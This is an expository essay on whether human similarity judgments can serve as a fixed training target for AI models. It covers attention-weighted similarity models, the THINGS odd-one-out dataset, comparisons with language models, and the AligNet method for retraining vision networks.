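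## Round objects judged by size or by kind

If similarity judgments changed in a simple way from one task to the next, researchers would not need a separate table of similarities for each task. In 1986 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky proposed a model in which each item keeps a fixed position in a mental space, and the task changes only how much each dimension counts. If this is right, an AI model can still learn one stable representation, as long as it also learns a small set of weights for each task.

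### Fixed positions and attention weights

Write *i*₁ for the position of item *i* on the first dimension, *i*₂ for its position on the second, and so on. The distance between items *i* and *j* is

*d*(*i*, *j*) = √[*w*₁(*i*₁ − *j*₁)² + *w*₂(*i*₂ − *j*₂)² + …]

The *attention weights* *w* lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A large weight stretches the space along its dimension, and a small one shrinks it. Similarity is exp(−*cd*^*p*), where *c* controls how quickly similarity falls as the distance *d* grows. The exponent *p* is usually 2 for items that people easily confuse and 1 for items that they easily tell apart.

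Suppose the first dimension is kind, with fruit at 0 and artefacts at 1, and the second is size. An orange is at (0, 0.1), a tennis ball at (1, 0.1) and a watermelon at (0, 0.9). The table gives their distances under three weightings.

| Weight on kind | Weight on size | Orange to tennis ball | Orange to watermelon | Tennis ball to watermelon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
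| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The watermelon is nearest the orange when kind has a weight of 0.9, but the tennis ball is nearest when that weight is 0.1. The order changes at a weight of about 0.39, even though the objects themselves stay the same.

The weights on kind and size cannot produce every possible similarity table, unlike the weights in the ugly duckling argument. The tennis ball and the watermelon differ in both kind and size, so no weights make them the most similar pair. Because of this restriction, the model needs fewer numbers to handle a second question. Forty-six objects form 1,035 pairs, so a new table would need 1,035 numbers, while reweighting the two dimensions needs only their relative weight.

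### One map and four ways of sorting

Nosofsky's 1986 tests had only two participants, who each completed more than 12,000 trials. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky (1989) tried the model on larger groups with much less practice. The items were 16 semicircles in four sizes, each containing a line from the centre to the edge at one of four angles.

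Nosofsky showed 37 students semicircles one at a time, for 150 milliseconds each, and asked them to report the size and angle of each one. People tend to confuse similar things, so he used their errors to place the semicircles on a map, with similar ones close together. Four other groups, of 37 to 41 students each, learned to sort the same semicircles into two categories. The category depended on size alone for one group, angle alone for another, and both for the other two.

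The model assumes that people compare an item with the examples they remember and favour the category whose examples are more similar to it in total. Nosofsky kept the map from the first group and fitted just three numbers to each sorting task: an attention weight, the value of *c* and a bias towards one category. With these, the model had to reproduce how often people put each of the 16 semicircles in the first category.

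| Sorting task | Fitted weight on angle | Variance explained | Variance explained with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| by size | 0.10 | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| by angle | 0.98 | 99.6% | 86.4% |
| small with steep lines or large with shallow ones, against the rest | 0.80 | 95.2% | 83.1% |
| by angle, with one exception in each category | 0.81 | 98.4% | 85.0% |

In the angle task, students classified a semicircle they had not seen during training. It was very similar overall to an example from the second category, but its angle was closer to those in the first. Students put it in the first category 57% of the time. The model predicted 56% with the fitted weights and only 18% with equal weights.

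This is good evidence that one map can serve several tasks, but the test favoured the model in some ways. Nosofsky analysed only students who had performed well in training, which excluded 42 of the 83 in the angle task, probably including students who failed to concentrate on angle. The experiment also measured sorting rather than similarity, so, as with the things to save from a fire, people may have ignored size only when choosing a category. Nosofsky leaves open whether attention changes how similar things look or only how people judge them. He also shows that a rival theory, in which people perceive some dimensions more precisely than others, can produce the same boundary between categories.

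Nosofsky also knew that the drawings differed in size and angle. Rotating a map doesn't change the straight-line distances on it, so the students' errors could not show which direction was size and which was angle. Nosofsky rotated the map until its axes matched those two properties. For ordinary objects, such as the contents of a kitchen, nobody has a list of the right properties to check against.

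### Why a second question helps to find the axes

Carroll and Chang's *Analysis of Individual Differences in Multidimensional Scaling* (1970) offers a solution called INDSCAL, short for individual differences scaling. It takes a separate table of similarities from each judge and estimates one map shared by all the judges, along with each judge's own weights for its axes. The distance formula is the same as Nosofsky's, except that the weights belong to people instead of tasks. In a commentary for the Psychometric Society, Willem Heiser credits the underlying model to C. B. Horan and explains that researchers had usually averaged the judges' tables because they assumed that differences between judges were random.

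The orange, tennis ball and watermelon show why the differences are useful. The ball is 1 unit from the orange along the kind axis, and the watermelon is 0.8 units from it along the size axis. If we turn both axes by 45 degrees around the orange, the ball is at (0.71, −0.71) and the watermelon is at (0.57, 0.57). With equal weights, the three distances are the same on both pairs of axes, so we cannot tell from a single table which pair people use.

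Moving weight from one axis to the other can change the distances from the orange on the original axes, but not on the new ones. This is because the ball's difference from the orange is equal on the two new axes, and the watermelon's is too. The ball stays at 0.71 and the watermelon at 0.57, so the watermelon is always nearer. If a second group judges by size and finds the ball nearer, the new axes must be wrong.

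This works only if the second group weights the axes in a different ratio. Asking another thousand people the first question would make the distances more precise but would not show which way the axes point. Harshman and Lundy (1996), in *Uniqueness Proof for a Family of Models*, call the ability to identify the axes the "intrinsic axis property" and trace proofs of it to 1955. INDSCAL relies on differences between people for the variation in weights, but researchers training a model can create that variation deliberately by asking about size, kind, use and so on.

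A good fit does not guarantee that the axes are correct. Robert MacCallum simulated judgments from people whose dimensions were not at right angles, which breaks one of INDSCAL's assumptions. INDSCAL still fitted the data extremely well, but the maps were systematically distorted and some of the weights were negative. A negative weight is a useful warning sign because it would mean that a larger difference on a dimension makes two things more similar.

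### What remains of the property nobody asked about

If people could ignore a property completely, its weight would be zero. In *An Integrated Model of Semantics and Control*, Giallanza, Campbell and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do this, using the names of 25 artefacts and 21 fruits and vegetables, all roughly spherical. The two groups covered about the same range of sizes. The researchers looked up each object's average diameter online.

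On each trial, people saw a target and two options. One group of 36 people chose the option that was more similar in size, and another 36 chose the one that was "a more similar kind of thing". For a softball, an apple is the better match in size and a golf ball is the better match in kind. The researchers fitted a two-dimensional map to each group's roughly 3,600 choices.

They then checked how strongly an object's position along the longest direction of each map was related to its size and kind. For size, they correlated position with the logarithm of the object's diameter. For kind, they used AUC, the chance that position puts a randomly chosen artefact and a randomly chosen plant in the right order. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

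| Question people answered | Correlation with true size | AUC for artefact or plant |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more similar in size? | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Which is a more similar kind of thing? | 0.60 | 0.96 |

The question clearly changed the judgments, but each group's map still reflected the property that group wasn't asked about. Position on the map explained about 90% of the variation in size (0.95 squared) for the group judging by size, and 36% for the group judging by kind. Giallanza and colleagues conclude that people emphasize the dimension they need without discarding the others.

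What was left over has other possible explanations. In about half of all possible triplets, the two options are both artefacts or both plants, so this distinction cannot settle which is closer in kind to the target. If the target is an orange and the options are a lemon and a watermelon, people may use size to break the tie. Size also goes with finer distinctions of kind, because berries are small and melons are large, so someone who thought only about kind could still arrange the fruit partly by size. Researchers could separate these explanations by looking at triplets in which the stated property clearly favours one option and the unstated property favours the other.

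The results also don't fit a simple stretch perfectly. If kind and size were perpendicular axes, and the kind question only stretched the kind axis, an object's position on that axis should have little correlation with its size, because the sizes were roughly balanced between artefacts and plants. The actual correlation, 0.60, is much higher. The link between size and finer kinds could explain it, as could some imbalance in the sizes. The researchers fitted a separate map to each group's choices, so these figures don't show how well one shared map with two sets of weights would have predicted both groups' choices.

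Giallanza and colleagues also built a neural network that allows more flexibility than reweighting. One layer represents each item with the same pattern of activity whatever the question, another represents the question, and a third combines the two. They trained it to produce the properties of 350 items in answer to 36 types of question, such as what an item looks like or how big it is.

The fixed layer predicted open similarity judgments well. When 30 people completed 234 triplets without being told in what respect to compare the items, the layer matched the majority's choice on 76% of them, about as often as an individual person did. When asked about size, the network spread the items out by size in its combined layer, but living and nonliving things remained partly separate (AUC 0.76). When the question was about category, size was much harder to recover from the network (a correlation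 of 0.2) than from people's judgments of kind, although the network and the people judged different objects.

In this network, a question about size can affect different items differently. Giallanza and colleagues argue that it should, because size goes with different things in different domains. A large animal may be dangerous, while a large seashell may only be too big for a pocket. If people think this way, a single weight for size will be only an approximation, and it will work better for fruit and balls than for a mixture of animals and shells.

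### Language models that favour kind

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, gave the same 46 objects to three open language models: Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion. Each model answered 2,500 triplets under each method. The prompt asked which option was most similar to the target, and either specified size or kind or left the basis for similarity open. The researchers fitted a map to each set of answers, then rotated and rescaled it to match a human map as closely as possible before correlating the two.

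| Model | No respect, against human kind map | No respect, against human size map | Asked for kind, against human kind map | Asked for size, against human size map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.34 |

When the prompt did not say how to compare the objects, all three models matched the human map for kind better than the one for size. Asking them to judge by size improved the match with the human size map only for the largest model. The match barely changed for the smaller Gemma model and fell from 0.57 to 0.34 for Qwen. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not help either, and correlations with the size map ranged from 0.14 to 0.44.

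Studdiford and colleagues also tried to change the answers by intervening inside the networks. One method adds a vector, representing the difference between two sets of examples, to the network's internal activity. These interventions produced fewer correct answers than prompts did, for both size and kind. The interventions' best match with the human size map was 0.56, from the smaller Gemma model, which had already scored 0.55 with an ordinary prompt that didn't specify size or kind.

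A preference for kind is not necessarily a defect, because people might also favour kind if they weren't told whether to judge by size or kind. The human data don't show this either way, because every judgment in them was of either size or kind. The two human maps share some structure, which probably accounts for part of the 0.50 to 0.57 match with the size map.

The poor results when the prompt did ask for size are harder to excuse, because the question was clear and the human size map follows true diameter closely. But these are small models from 2024, and according to the study, larger models may behave differently. Much stronger models are now available, and they can probably give the diameters of fruit and balls more accurately. That may not be enough to make their maps match the human one, because the kind of object also slightly affects people's size judgments. A model that answered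 by diameter alone would get every question right but would not reproduce this effect.

### The same structure from different tasks

The results for round objects seem to conflict with *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023), which found that people's concepts are very stable. The study estimated the similarities among 30 things, 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, in three ways. Dutch speakers in Belgium listed and checked the properties of each thing, 18 American online workers judged triplets, and 10 others rated all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

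The maps from these tasks agreed closely despite differences in language, country and method. Distances from the property lists accounted for 96% of the variation in distances from the triplets and 84% in distances from the ratings. The figure for triplets and ratings was 72%.

These findings are compatible because none of the three tasks specified the respect in which people should judge similarity. Suresh and colleagues changed how they asked about similarity, while Giallanza and colleagues changed what they asked people to compare. On Nosofsky's account, people may use much the same weights whenever a question leaves the respect unspecified, and different weights when it specifies size.

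The choice of items probably also made the maps agree more. A hammer is so unlike a lizard that any reasonable task will separate tools from reptiles, and the triplets and ratings showed comparatively little structure within the two groups. If the gap between the groups accounted for 85% of the spread in each of two maps, the maps would share about 72% of their variation even if their arrangements within each group were unrelated. The figures are therefore strong evidence that people consistently separate tools from reptiles, but weaker evidence that they agree on whether a chisel is more like a saw or a nail. A set containing only tools would be a harder test of agreement.

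The language models were less consistent. Suresh and colleagues gave the three tasks to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and compared its maps with the human ones. The table shows the percentage of variation the maps shared.

| GPT-3 task | Human property lists | Human triplets | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| property lists | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

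GPT-3's inconsistency came mainly from its ratings, which shared less than half of their variation with its own property lists and triplets. Its property lists and triplets shared 72% of their variation with each other, the same as human triplets and ratings. GPT-3 may simply have used the seven-point rating scale badly. Two models from Google's FLAN family, which took only the triplet and rating tasks, were also inconsistent. Asking some of the models to reason step by step brought their maps closer to the human ones, but did not make any model as consistent across tasks as people were.

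Suresh and colleagues suggest that people draw on a stable core of knowledge in all three tasks, and that language models may lack one because they compute each word's meaning from the surrounding text. This goes further than results from such early models can support. A model released in 2026 might use a rating scale far more consistently, but we can't tell from the GPT-3 figures whether it would. Consistency across methods is still a useful check on any model that researchers score against human judgments. If a model agrees with people on triplets but not on ratings, a single alignment score will depend on which task the researchers chose.

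### Learning weights instead of new tables

Attention weights would require only a small change to the dot product that Muttenthaler and colleagues used in training. A model that takes account of the respect could use

*s*(*i*, *j*) = *w*₁*i*₁*j*₁ + *w*₂*i*₂*j*₂ + …

with one set of weights for size, another for kind, and so on. INDSCAL's own calculations use the same weighted product. The embeddings would stay the same for every question, and the training data would have to include answers to several questions about the same items.

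Reweighting requires more weights for a large network than for the map of round objects. An embedding with 1,000 numbers needs 1,000 weights for each question, and weights fitted to a few hundred judgments could easily fit noise. Reducing the embeddings to a few dozen dimensions first would help, as would penalising weights that depart from the values for the open question without improving predictions. Researchers should then compare the shared map with a separate map for each question, using judgments that were not used to fit either. If the separate maps predict much better, reweighting is too simple.

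Some of the earlier results show the limits of reweighting. The people whose choices between shapes formed a cycle must have changed their weights from one pair of options to the next. Reweighting can't restore a property that the embedding has lost, such as whether a photo album is full or empty. A model also has to infer the weights for a new goal, which some recent work does from an image that supplies the context.

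Most large collections of similarity judgments contain answers only to the open question. People may weight the dimensions differently when they answer it, but those differences can't help identify the axes once researchers pool the answers without recording who gave them. A map fitted to such data, like the one built from millions of odd-one-out choices, needs a further assumption to determine which of its directions correspond to properties people would recognise.

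## One map of 1,854 objects from 4.7 million judgments

The human similarity data that AI researchers use most come from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) describes 4.70 million odd-one-out choices from 12,340 people and a single map fitted to those choices. Other researchers often treat this map as the human standard. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), for example, uses it as a "ground-truth human semantic space", and *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses it as a target for multimodal language models.

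### Three photographs and no stated respect

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw three photographs side by side and clicked the odd one out. The researchers told them to focus on the object but didn't specify a basis for comparison. Each set of 20 choices paid 10 cents, and a typical choice took just under three seconds. The researchers discarded about 15% of the choices, mainly those from people who answered very quickly or repetitively.

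The 1,854 objects can form about 1.06 billion triplets, so the data cover roughly 0.4% of them. Each pair of objects appeared together about eight times, nearly always with a different third object.

That third object serves as the context. In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) built an earlier map from 1.45 million of the choices. They give the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair the two if the third object is a table, because both are food, but pair the milk with wine if the third object is wine. They treat the third objects as a stand-in for the many situations in which people come across a thing.

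Researchers then define the similarity of two objects as the share of triplets in which people group them, across all third objects. This share is an average over contexts, so it depends on which objects are in the collection, although Hebart and colleagues describe it as a way to measure similarity independently of context. If THINGS contained more drinks, people would pair milk with the tomato less often, and their measured similarity would be lower.

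### Fitting the map

The method, SPoSE (short for sparse positive similarity embedding), gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists, and a softmax turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities, as in the formula that Muttenthaler and colleagues used. Training looks for the numbers that minimise

−Σ log *p*(chosen pair) + λ Σ *x*

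where the first sum covers all the choices and the second covers all the numbers *x* in the map. The second term makes every number above zero costly, so most of them shrink to almost nothing.

A toy map with three dimensions shows how fixed numbers can handle a changing third object.

| Object | Food | Drink | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| tomato | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| milk | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| wine | 1 | 2 | 0 |
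| table | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the model, tomato and milk have a similarity of 2.25 whatever the third object is. When the third object is a table, the model gives tomato and milk a 0.83 probability of being chosen as the most similar pair. When it is wine, the probability falls to 0.09, because milk and wine have a similarity of 4.5. A fixed target is therefore compatible with choices that depend on the third object.

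The penalty on large numbers also helps determine the direction of the axes, which answers to a single open question can't determine by themselves. Suppose two objects are at (2, 0) and (0, 2). Turning the axes by 45 degrees moves them to (1.41, 1.41) and (−1.41, 1.41) and leaves every dot product the same. But one number is now negative, which SPoSE doesn't allow, and the total size of the numbers has risen from 4 to 5.66. SPoSE therefore favors axes on which each object has only a few properties. That assumption is reasonable for "animal" or "made of metal", which don't apply to most objects, but less so for size, because every object has a size.

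Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and kept 49 after dropping those whose values had shrunk to nearly zero. Half of the objects had values above zero on 14 or fewer dimensions. When they repeated the fit from 11 other random starting points, they got 47 to 50 dimensions each time, and on average about 39 of them had a close match in another run. The full data set gave 66 dimensions, partly because some of the earlier dimensions split, such as one that had mixed plants with the colour green.

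The 66-dimensional map predicts 64.1% of new choices, compared with 33% for guessing. Estimates of the noise ceiling range from 67% to 69%, so there seems to be little room to improve the map's predictions.

### What one map learns from hidden contexts

Zheng and colleagues also give the example of a tomato, a lipstick and a rock. A person could pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both. According to *Mental representations of objects reflect the ways in which we interact* (2020), Zheng's team suggests that people imagine situations in which they might find or use the objects. If so, each answer depends on a context that the data don't record.

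Let π_*c* be the probability that a judge has context *c* in mind, and *p_c*(*y*) the probability of answer *y* in that context. A map that doesn't know the context must make one prediction *q*(*y*) for the triplet. Its average loss is

−Σ_*c* π_*c* Σ_*y* *p_c*(*y*) log *q*(*y*) = −Σ_*y* *p̄*(*y*) log *q*(*y*)

where *p̄*(*y*) = Σ_*c* π_*c* *p_c*(*y*) is the average of the answers, weighted by how common each context is. The contexts affect the loss only through this average, so the best prediction is *q* = *p̄*. The loss is then *H*(*p̄*), the entropy of the average, which measures how unpredictable the pooled answers are.

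A model that knows the context can predict *p_c* instead, and its average loss is Σ_*c* π_*c* *H*(*p_c*). The difference between the two,

*H*(*p̄*) − Σ_*c* π_*c* *H*(*p_c*)

is the *mutual information* between context and answer, meaning how much the context reveals about the answer. More data or a larger map can't remove this extra loss, because the missing information was never in the input.

Suppose 60% of judges think of colour and choose the lipstick, while 40% think of throwing and choose the rock. The table shows the best possible results when judges always follow their context, and when they follow it 90% of the time and otherwise give the opposite answer.

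| Judges follow their context | Accuracy, context unknown | Accuracy, context known | Loss, context unknown | Loss, context known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | 60% | 100% | 0.97 bits | 0 bits |
| 90% of the time | 58% | 90% | 0.98 bits | 0.47 bits |

The pooled answers look almost the same in both cases. In the first, all of the loss comes from not knowing the context. In the second, about half does, and the rest comes from the judges' inconsistency.

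A map that predicts 60% and 40% makes the tomato's similarity to the lipstick only 0.41 (the natural logarithm of 60/40) higher than its similarity to the rock. That looks like a mild preference, but every judge in the first case has a firm one. The prediction also depends on the mixture of contexts in the training data. If the people who use the map think of throwing 60% of the time, its accuracy drops to 40% and its loss rises to 1.09 bits, which is worse than giving the lipstick and the rock equal chances.

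A real map will usually do worse than *p̄* because it can't adjust each triplet separately. The same 66 numbers represent the tomato in all of its roughly 1.7 million triplets.

### What the noise ceiling mixes together

Zheng and colleagues estimated the ceiling by taking the most popular answer to each triplet and averaging its share of the roughly 25 votes. This slightly overstates what a model can achieve. Even if everyone guessed at random, the most popular of the three answers would get about 43% of 25 votes.

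The more serious difficulty is that the same split in judgments can have different causes. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not distinguish one person's inconsistency from differences between people. The judgments may also compare the objects in different respects. The table shows the best attainable accuracy for three explanations of a 60/40 split.

| Why the answers split | Knowing only the triplet | Knowing who the judge is | Knowing the respect in mind |
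|---|---|---|---|
| everyone is undecided and picks the lipstick 60% of the time | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% of people always go by colour, the rest by throwing | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| everyone goes by colour on 60% of occasions and by throwing on the rest | 60% | 60% | 100% |

Only undecided judges produce noise that no model could predict. Yet the ceiling is 60% in all three rows.

Hebart and colleagues collected some evidence on this by showing people the same triplet twice. The ceiling for a single person was 86%, compared with 68% to 69% between people on the same kind of test. They conclude that models of individual people could explain many more of the answers. But the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later, or about a minute, so people may have remembered their answer or still had colour in mind. The result therefore shows that much of the disagreement isn't momentary guessing, but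 it doesn't show whether the same person would go by colour again next week.

*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) shows that a model can learn some of these differences from very few answers. On odd-one-out choices among photographs of faces, a model that ignored who was answering predicted 58.8% correctly. When it used 20 of a person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave each shared dimension, it predicted 65.0% of their other choices. The gain was nearly as large for faces the model had never seen (57.4% to 62.9%).

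Giving the model more freedom than reweighting allows hardly improved its predictions of these choices, which supports the attention weights of Nosofsky and INDSCAL. Faces may differ from ordinary objects, since nobody has to decide whether to compare two faces by kind or by use. But a six-point gain is larger than the gap of about four points between the THINGS map and its ceiling, so the remaining disagreement in THINGS is worth testing the same way.

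### The case for a stable core

The map still isn't arbitrary. People label its dimensions consistently, and the labels cover kinds (animal, food), materials (metal, wood), uses and appearance (red). The map also predicts judgments about combinations of objects that were not used to fit it. Zheng and colleagues chose 48 objects, removed every triplet that contained two of them, and fitted the map again. Its predicted similarities for pairs of those objects correlated at 0.90 with the share of triplets in which people grouped each pair.

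On single triplets from the same test, accuracy was only 59%. Pairwise similarities are easier to predict because each one averages answers over 46 third objects. The correlation is therefore strong evidence that the average is stable, but it does little to show that context doesn't matter.

The original map used one image per object, so its apple has one colour. To extend the map to new photographs, *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses a neural network to predict the 66 dimensions for each image, so a green apple can differ from a red one. Similarities predicted this way from the older 49 dimensions have correlated with human similarities at about 0.9 for mixed sets of objects, but at no more than about 0.54 for sets containing only animals, cars, fruit, furniture or vegetables. The stable part is therefore mostly the division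 into broad kinds, as with the tools and reptiles that Suresh and colleagues studied.

Language models provide another kind of support. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from models about the same 1,854 objects and fitted maps to those choices. The models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, according to Ramidi and Scharp (2026) in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. The maps had 66 interpretable dimensions, grouped objects much as the human map does, and matched activity patterns in several brain regions. Du and colleagues describe the models' representations as similar to human ones but not identical.

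The matching number of dimensions means little, because the number SPoSE keeps depends on how much data it gets. The match in what the dimensions represent is more impressive, but the models had learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so their agreement with people isn't independent evidence. If people usually describe objects by kind, a model trained on their descriptions will probably sort objects by kind too. That would explain why both maps agree on the open question, but it wouldn't show that either map would be right for a different question.

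In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) set a harder test. An algorithm had to match each object in the human map to its counterpart in a model's map using only the distances between objects within each map. For CLIP models, which learn from images with captions, the algorithm matched about 20% of objects correctly, compared with about 0.05% expected by chance. For models trained only on unlabelled images, it matched individual objects no better than chance but found the right category more often than chance. CLIP models therefore share some of the human map's detailed structure, but most objects were still matched incorrectly.

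### Whether models converge on one structure

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the stronger *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that all capable models are approaching the same representation of the world, whatever their data and training objective. Their main evidence was that items' nearest neighbours overlap more between larger vision and language models. If the hypothesis is right, the representation that models converge on might seem a natural fixed target.

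In 2026, researchers debated what converges. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) noted that wider and deeper models can get higher similarity scores by chance. After correcting for this, the paper found little convergence in measures of the whole structure, but agreement about close neighbours remained. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied that the neighbour measure depends only on which items are close, while the measures of the whole structure also compare distances. They joined all the items in each model into a tree with the shortest possible total length, and counted the links that two models shared. Larger models shared more links, but the trend weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match.

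Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the neighbour test. They also argue that the earlier correction may have removed a real trend, because it was applied to the best match among all pairs of layers. When they compared language models at a fixed layer, the trend kept its direction. They conclude that the studies disagree largely because their criteria differ in strength, and that the question of whether the whole structure converges is still open.

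This distinction matters a great deal for a fixed target. If one model places an apple, a lipstick and a rock at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from a tomato, and another places them at 1, 5 and 6, both rank the three objects in the same order, but training to match the distances would use different numbers. The evidence for agreement is weakest for the distances themselves.

Even complete convergence would not show that human similarity judgments can be a fixed target, because these studies compare one fixed embedding per item and can't show whether people use the same similarities for every purpose. Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share a good deal of structure but reject the idea that it must reflect a deeper level of reality. The shared structure could come from the embedding methods, human brains, or the fact that all the data come from people living on Earth.

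### A benchmark from November 2026

In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) measure how well embedding models match people's similarity judgments. Each of 115 volunteers made 25 comparisons, choosing which of two pairs of items was "more semantically similar". The items were words, photographs or a mixture. The volunteers had to compare meanings, but nobody told them whether to go by kind, use or anything else.

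Of the 12 embedding models tested, the best agreed with people 69% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. That was a text model, tested only on pairs of words. The five models that handle both words and images scored between 52% and 57% overall.

People agreed rather poorly with one another too. When a comparison had exactly two answers, they matched 53% of the time. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.056. For comparisons with three answers, a related measure was 0.077. Judging by the counts, nearly all the comparisons with two answers mixed words with images, so people may have agreed more on text-only comparisons. But among the 75 comparisons with more than 10 answers, the most popular choice still can't have averaged more than about 72% of the votes.

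This is partly a result of the design. The researchers shuffled a list of words and paired them at random, so most pairs had little in common and people had to find some connection. Li and colleagues treat the disagreement as a sign that people understand similarity differently. But people could equally have been guessing, and the researchers can't rule this out because nobody answered the same comparison twice. They plan to show some comparisons to everyone in the next version, but they will also need to repeat some for the same person to tell these explanations apart.

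A cheap experiment could show how much a missing respect contributes to the THINGS ceiling. Zheng and colleagues suggested asking people to group objects by a specific attribute, such as size or colour. Hebart and colleagues already have 1,000 triplets with about 40 answers each from different people. At the original rate of pay, collecting that many answers again for each of colour, use and kind would cost a total of $600 in payments to workers. The best test is whether the triplets that split people on the open question are the ones where colour, use and kind lead to different answers. If they are, a model should take the respect as an input instead of treating the split as noise. Higher agreement alone wouldn't prove much, since a narrower question may just be easier.

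## AligNet and the gains from training on one fixed similarity structure

Even if the THINGS judgments mix several respects in which objects can be similar, a model trained on them could be more useful than one that isn't. The best evidence is *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (*Nature*, 2025). Its method, AligNet, retrains whole vision networks on a single similarity structure derived from the THINGS choices. The retrained networks agree with people much more often and do better on many ordinary vision tasks, although the human judgments account for only part of the improvement.

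AligNet is meant to correct how networks arrange broad groups of things. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because of the colour and texture of the background. Ordinary training does little to prevent this. A network that learns to tell 1,000 classes apart has to separate tabby cats from raccoons, but its loss doesn't depend on whether tabbies end up nearer to other cats or to raccoons.

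### From a linear map to retraining

The 2023 experiments by Muttenthaler and colleagues with linear transformations show that agreement with people is not a sufficient goal, because two sets of similarities can match human choices about equally well but differ in how useful they are. For one CLIP model, a transformation fitted with few constraints and one that preserved local structure both raised agreement with the THINGS choices from 46.7% to about 60%. But the first lowered average accuracy at learning a class from five examples from 67.7% to 47.6%, while the second raised it to 69.9%.

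The gains were also limited to some networks. Networks trained only on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, improved on only two of the six tests of learning from few examples and hardly changed on the rest. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspected that these networks didn't represent the concepts people use. A linear transformation couldn't add missing concepts, because it can only emphasise or suppress what an embedding already contains.

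The obvious way to retrain the network is to train it directly on the THINGS choices. The AligNet paper tests this with two networks under many settings. In almost every case, the network became worse at recognising ImageNet classes from one example. It also matched the THINGS choices less well than a network trained with AligNet.

### The three steps of AligNet

The first step produces a *teacher*, a model that stands in for human judges. The team took SigLIP-So400m, a large network trained on images with captions, kept its weights fixed, and learned a linear map that turns each of its embeddings *x* into *x*′ = *Wx* + *b*.

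In 2023 the target had been the pair that a person chose. Here it is an estimate of how likely people are to choose each pair. To get these probabilities, the team fitted a separate statistical model to the THINGS choices. It gives each object an uncertain position on a map, and the team averaged its predictions over 50 random draws of the positions. If *p* is the human probability for a pair and *q* is the teacher's, training minimises

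average over triplets of Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*) + λ‖*W* − *w̄I*‖²

The sum over the three pairs in a triplet is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The second term is the 2023 penalty that pulls the map towards a uniform rescaling of the original space. In this term, *I* is the identity matrix and *w̄* is the average of the diagonal entries of *W*.

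Suppose 60% of people pair the tomato with the lipstick and 40% pair it with the rock. A teacher that gives these pairs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.31, even though it gives the more popular answer the higher probability. The loss falls to zero when its probabilities match the human split of 0.6 and 0.4. The teacher therefore learns how divided people are, but not whether they are divided because they are undecided or because they are comparing the objects in different respects.

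This step raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, where the noise ceiling is about 67%.

In the second step, the team used the teacher's adjusted embeddings to sort the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters. They then drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and labeled them with the teacher's probabilities for the three pairs, not with human judgments.

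The third step retrains other networks, the *students*, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. If *t* is the teacher's probability for a pair and *u* is the student's, the loss is

*L*(θ) = (1/*B*) Σ_triplets Σ_pairs *t* log(*t*/*u*) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here *B* is the number of triplets in a training batch, θ is the student's weights, and θ₀ is their values before retraining. The first term is large when the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's. The second is large when the weights have moved far from θ₀, and penalizing that movement helps the student keep what it learned before retraining. Both sets of probabilities come from a softmax of dot products. The student's dot products are divided by 100 first, which makes its probabilities less extreme.

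Because each image still has only one embedding, the result is a fixed target in the full sense.

Lampinen and Greff say that direct training on THINGS fails because it has too few images, so a large network overfits to them and forgets earlier skills. But the number of images may not be the main reason. When the team increased the number of ImageNet photographs used for the triplets by a factor of 1,000, learning from one example improved only slightly. The choice of triplets mattered more, and random triplets gave substantially worse results than triplets drawn from clusters. THINGS uses random triplets and records each answer as a single choice, so AligNet's sampling and its use of probabilities could explain much of its advantage.

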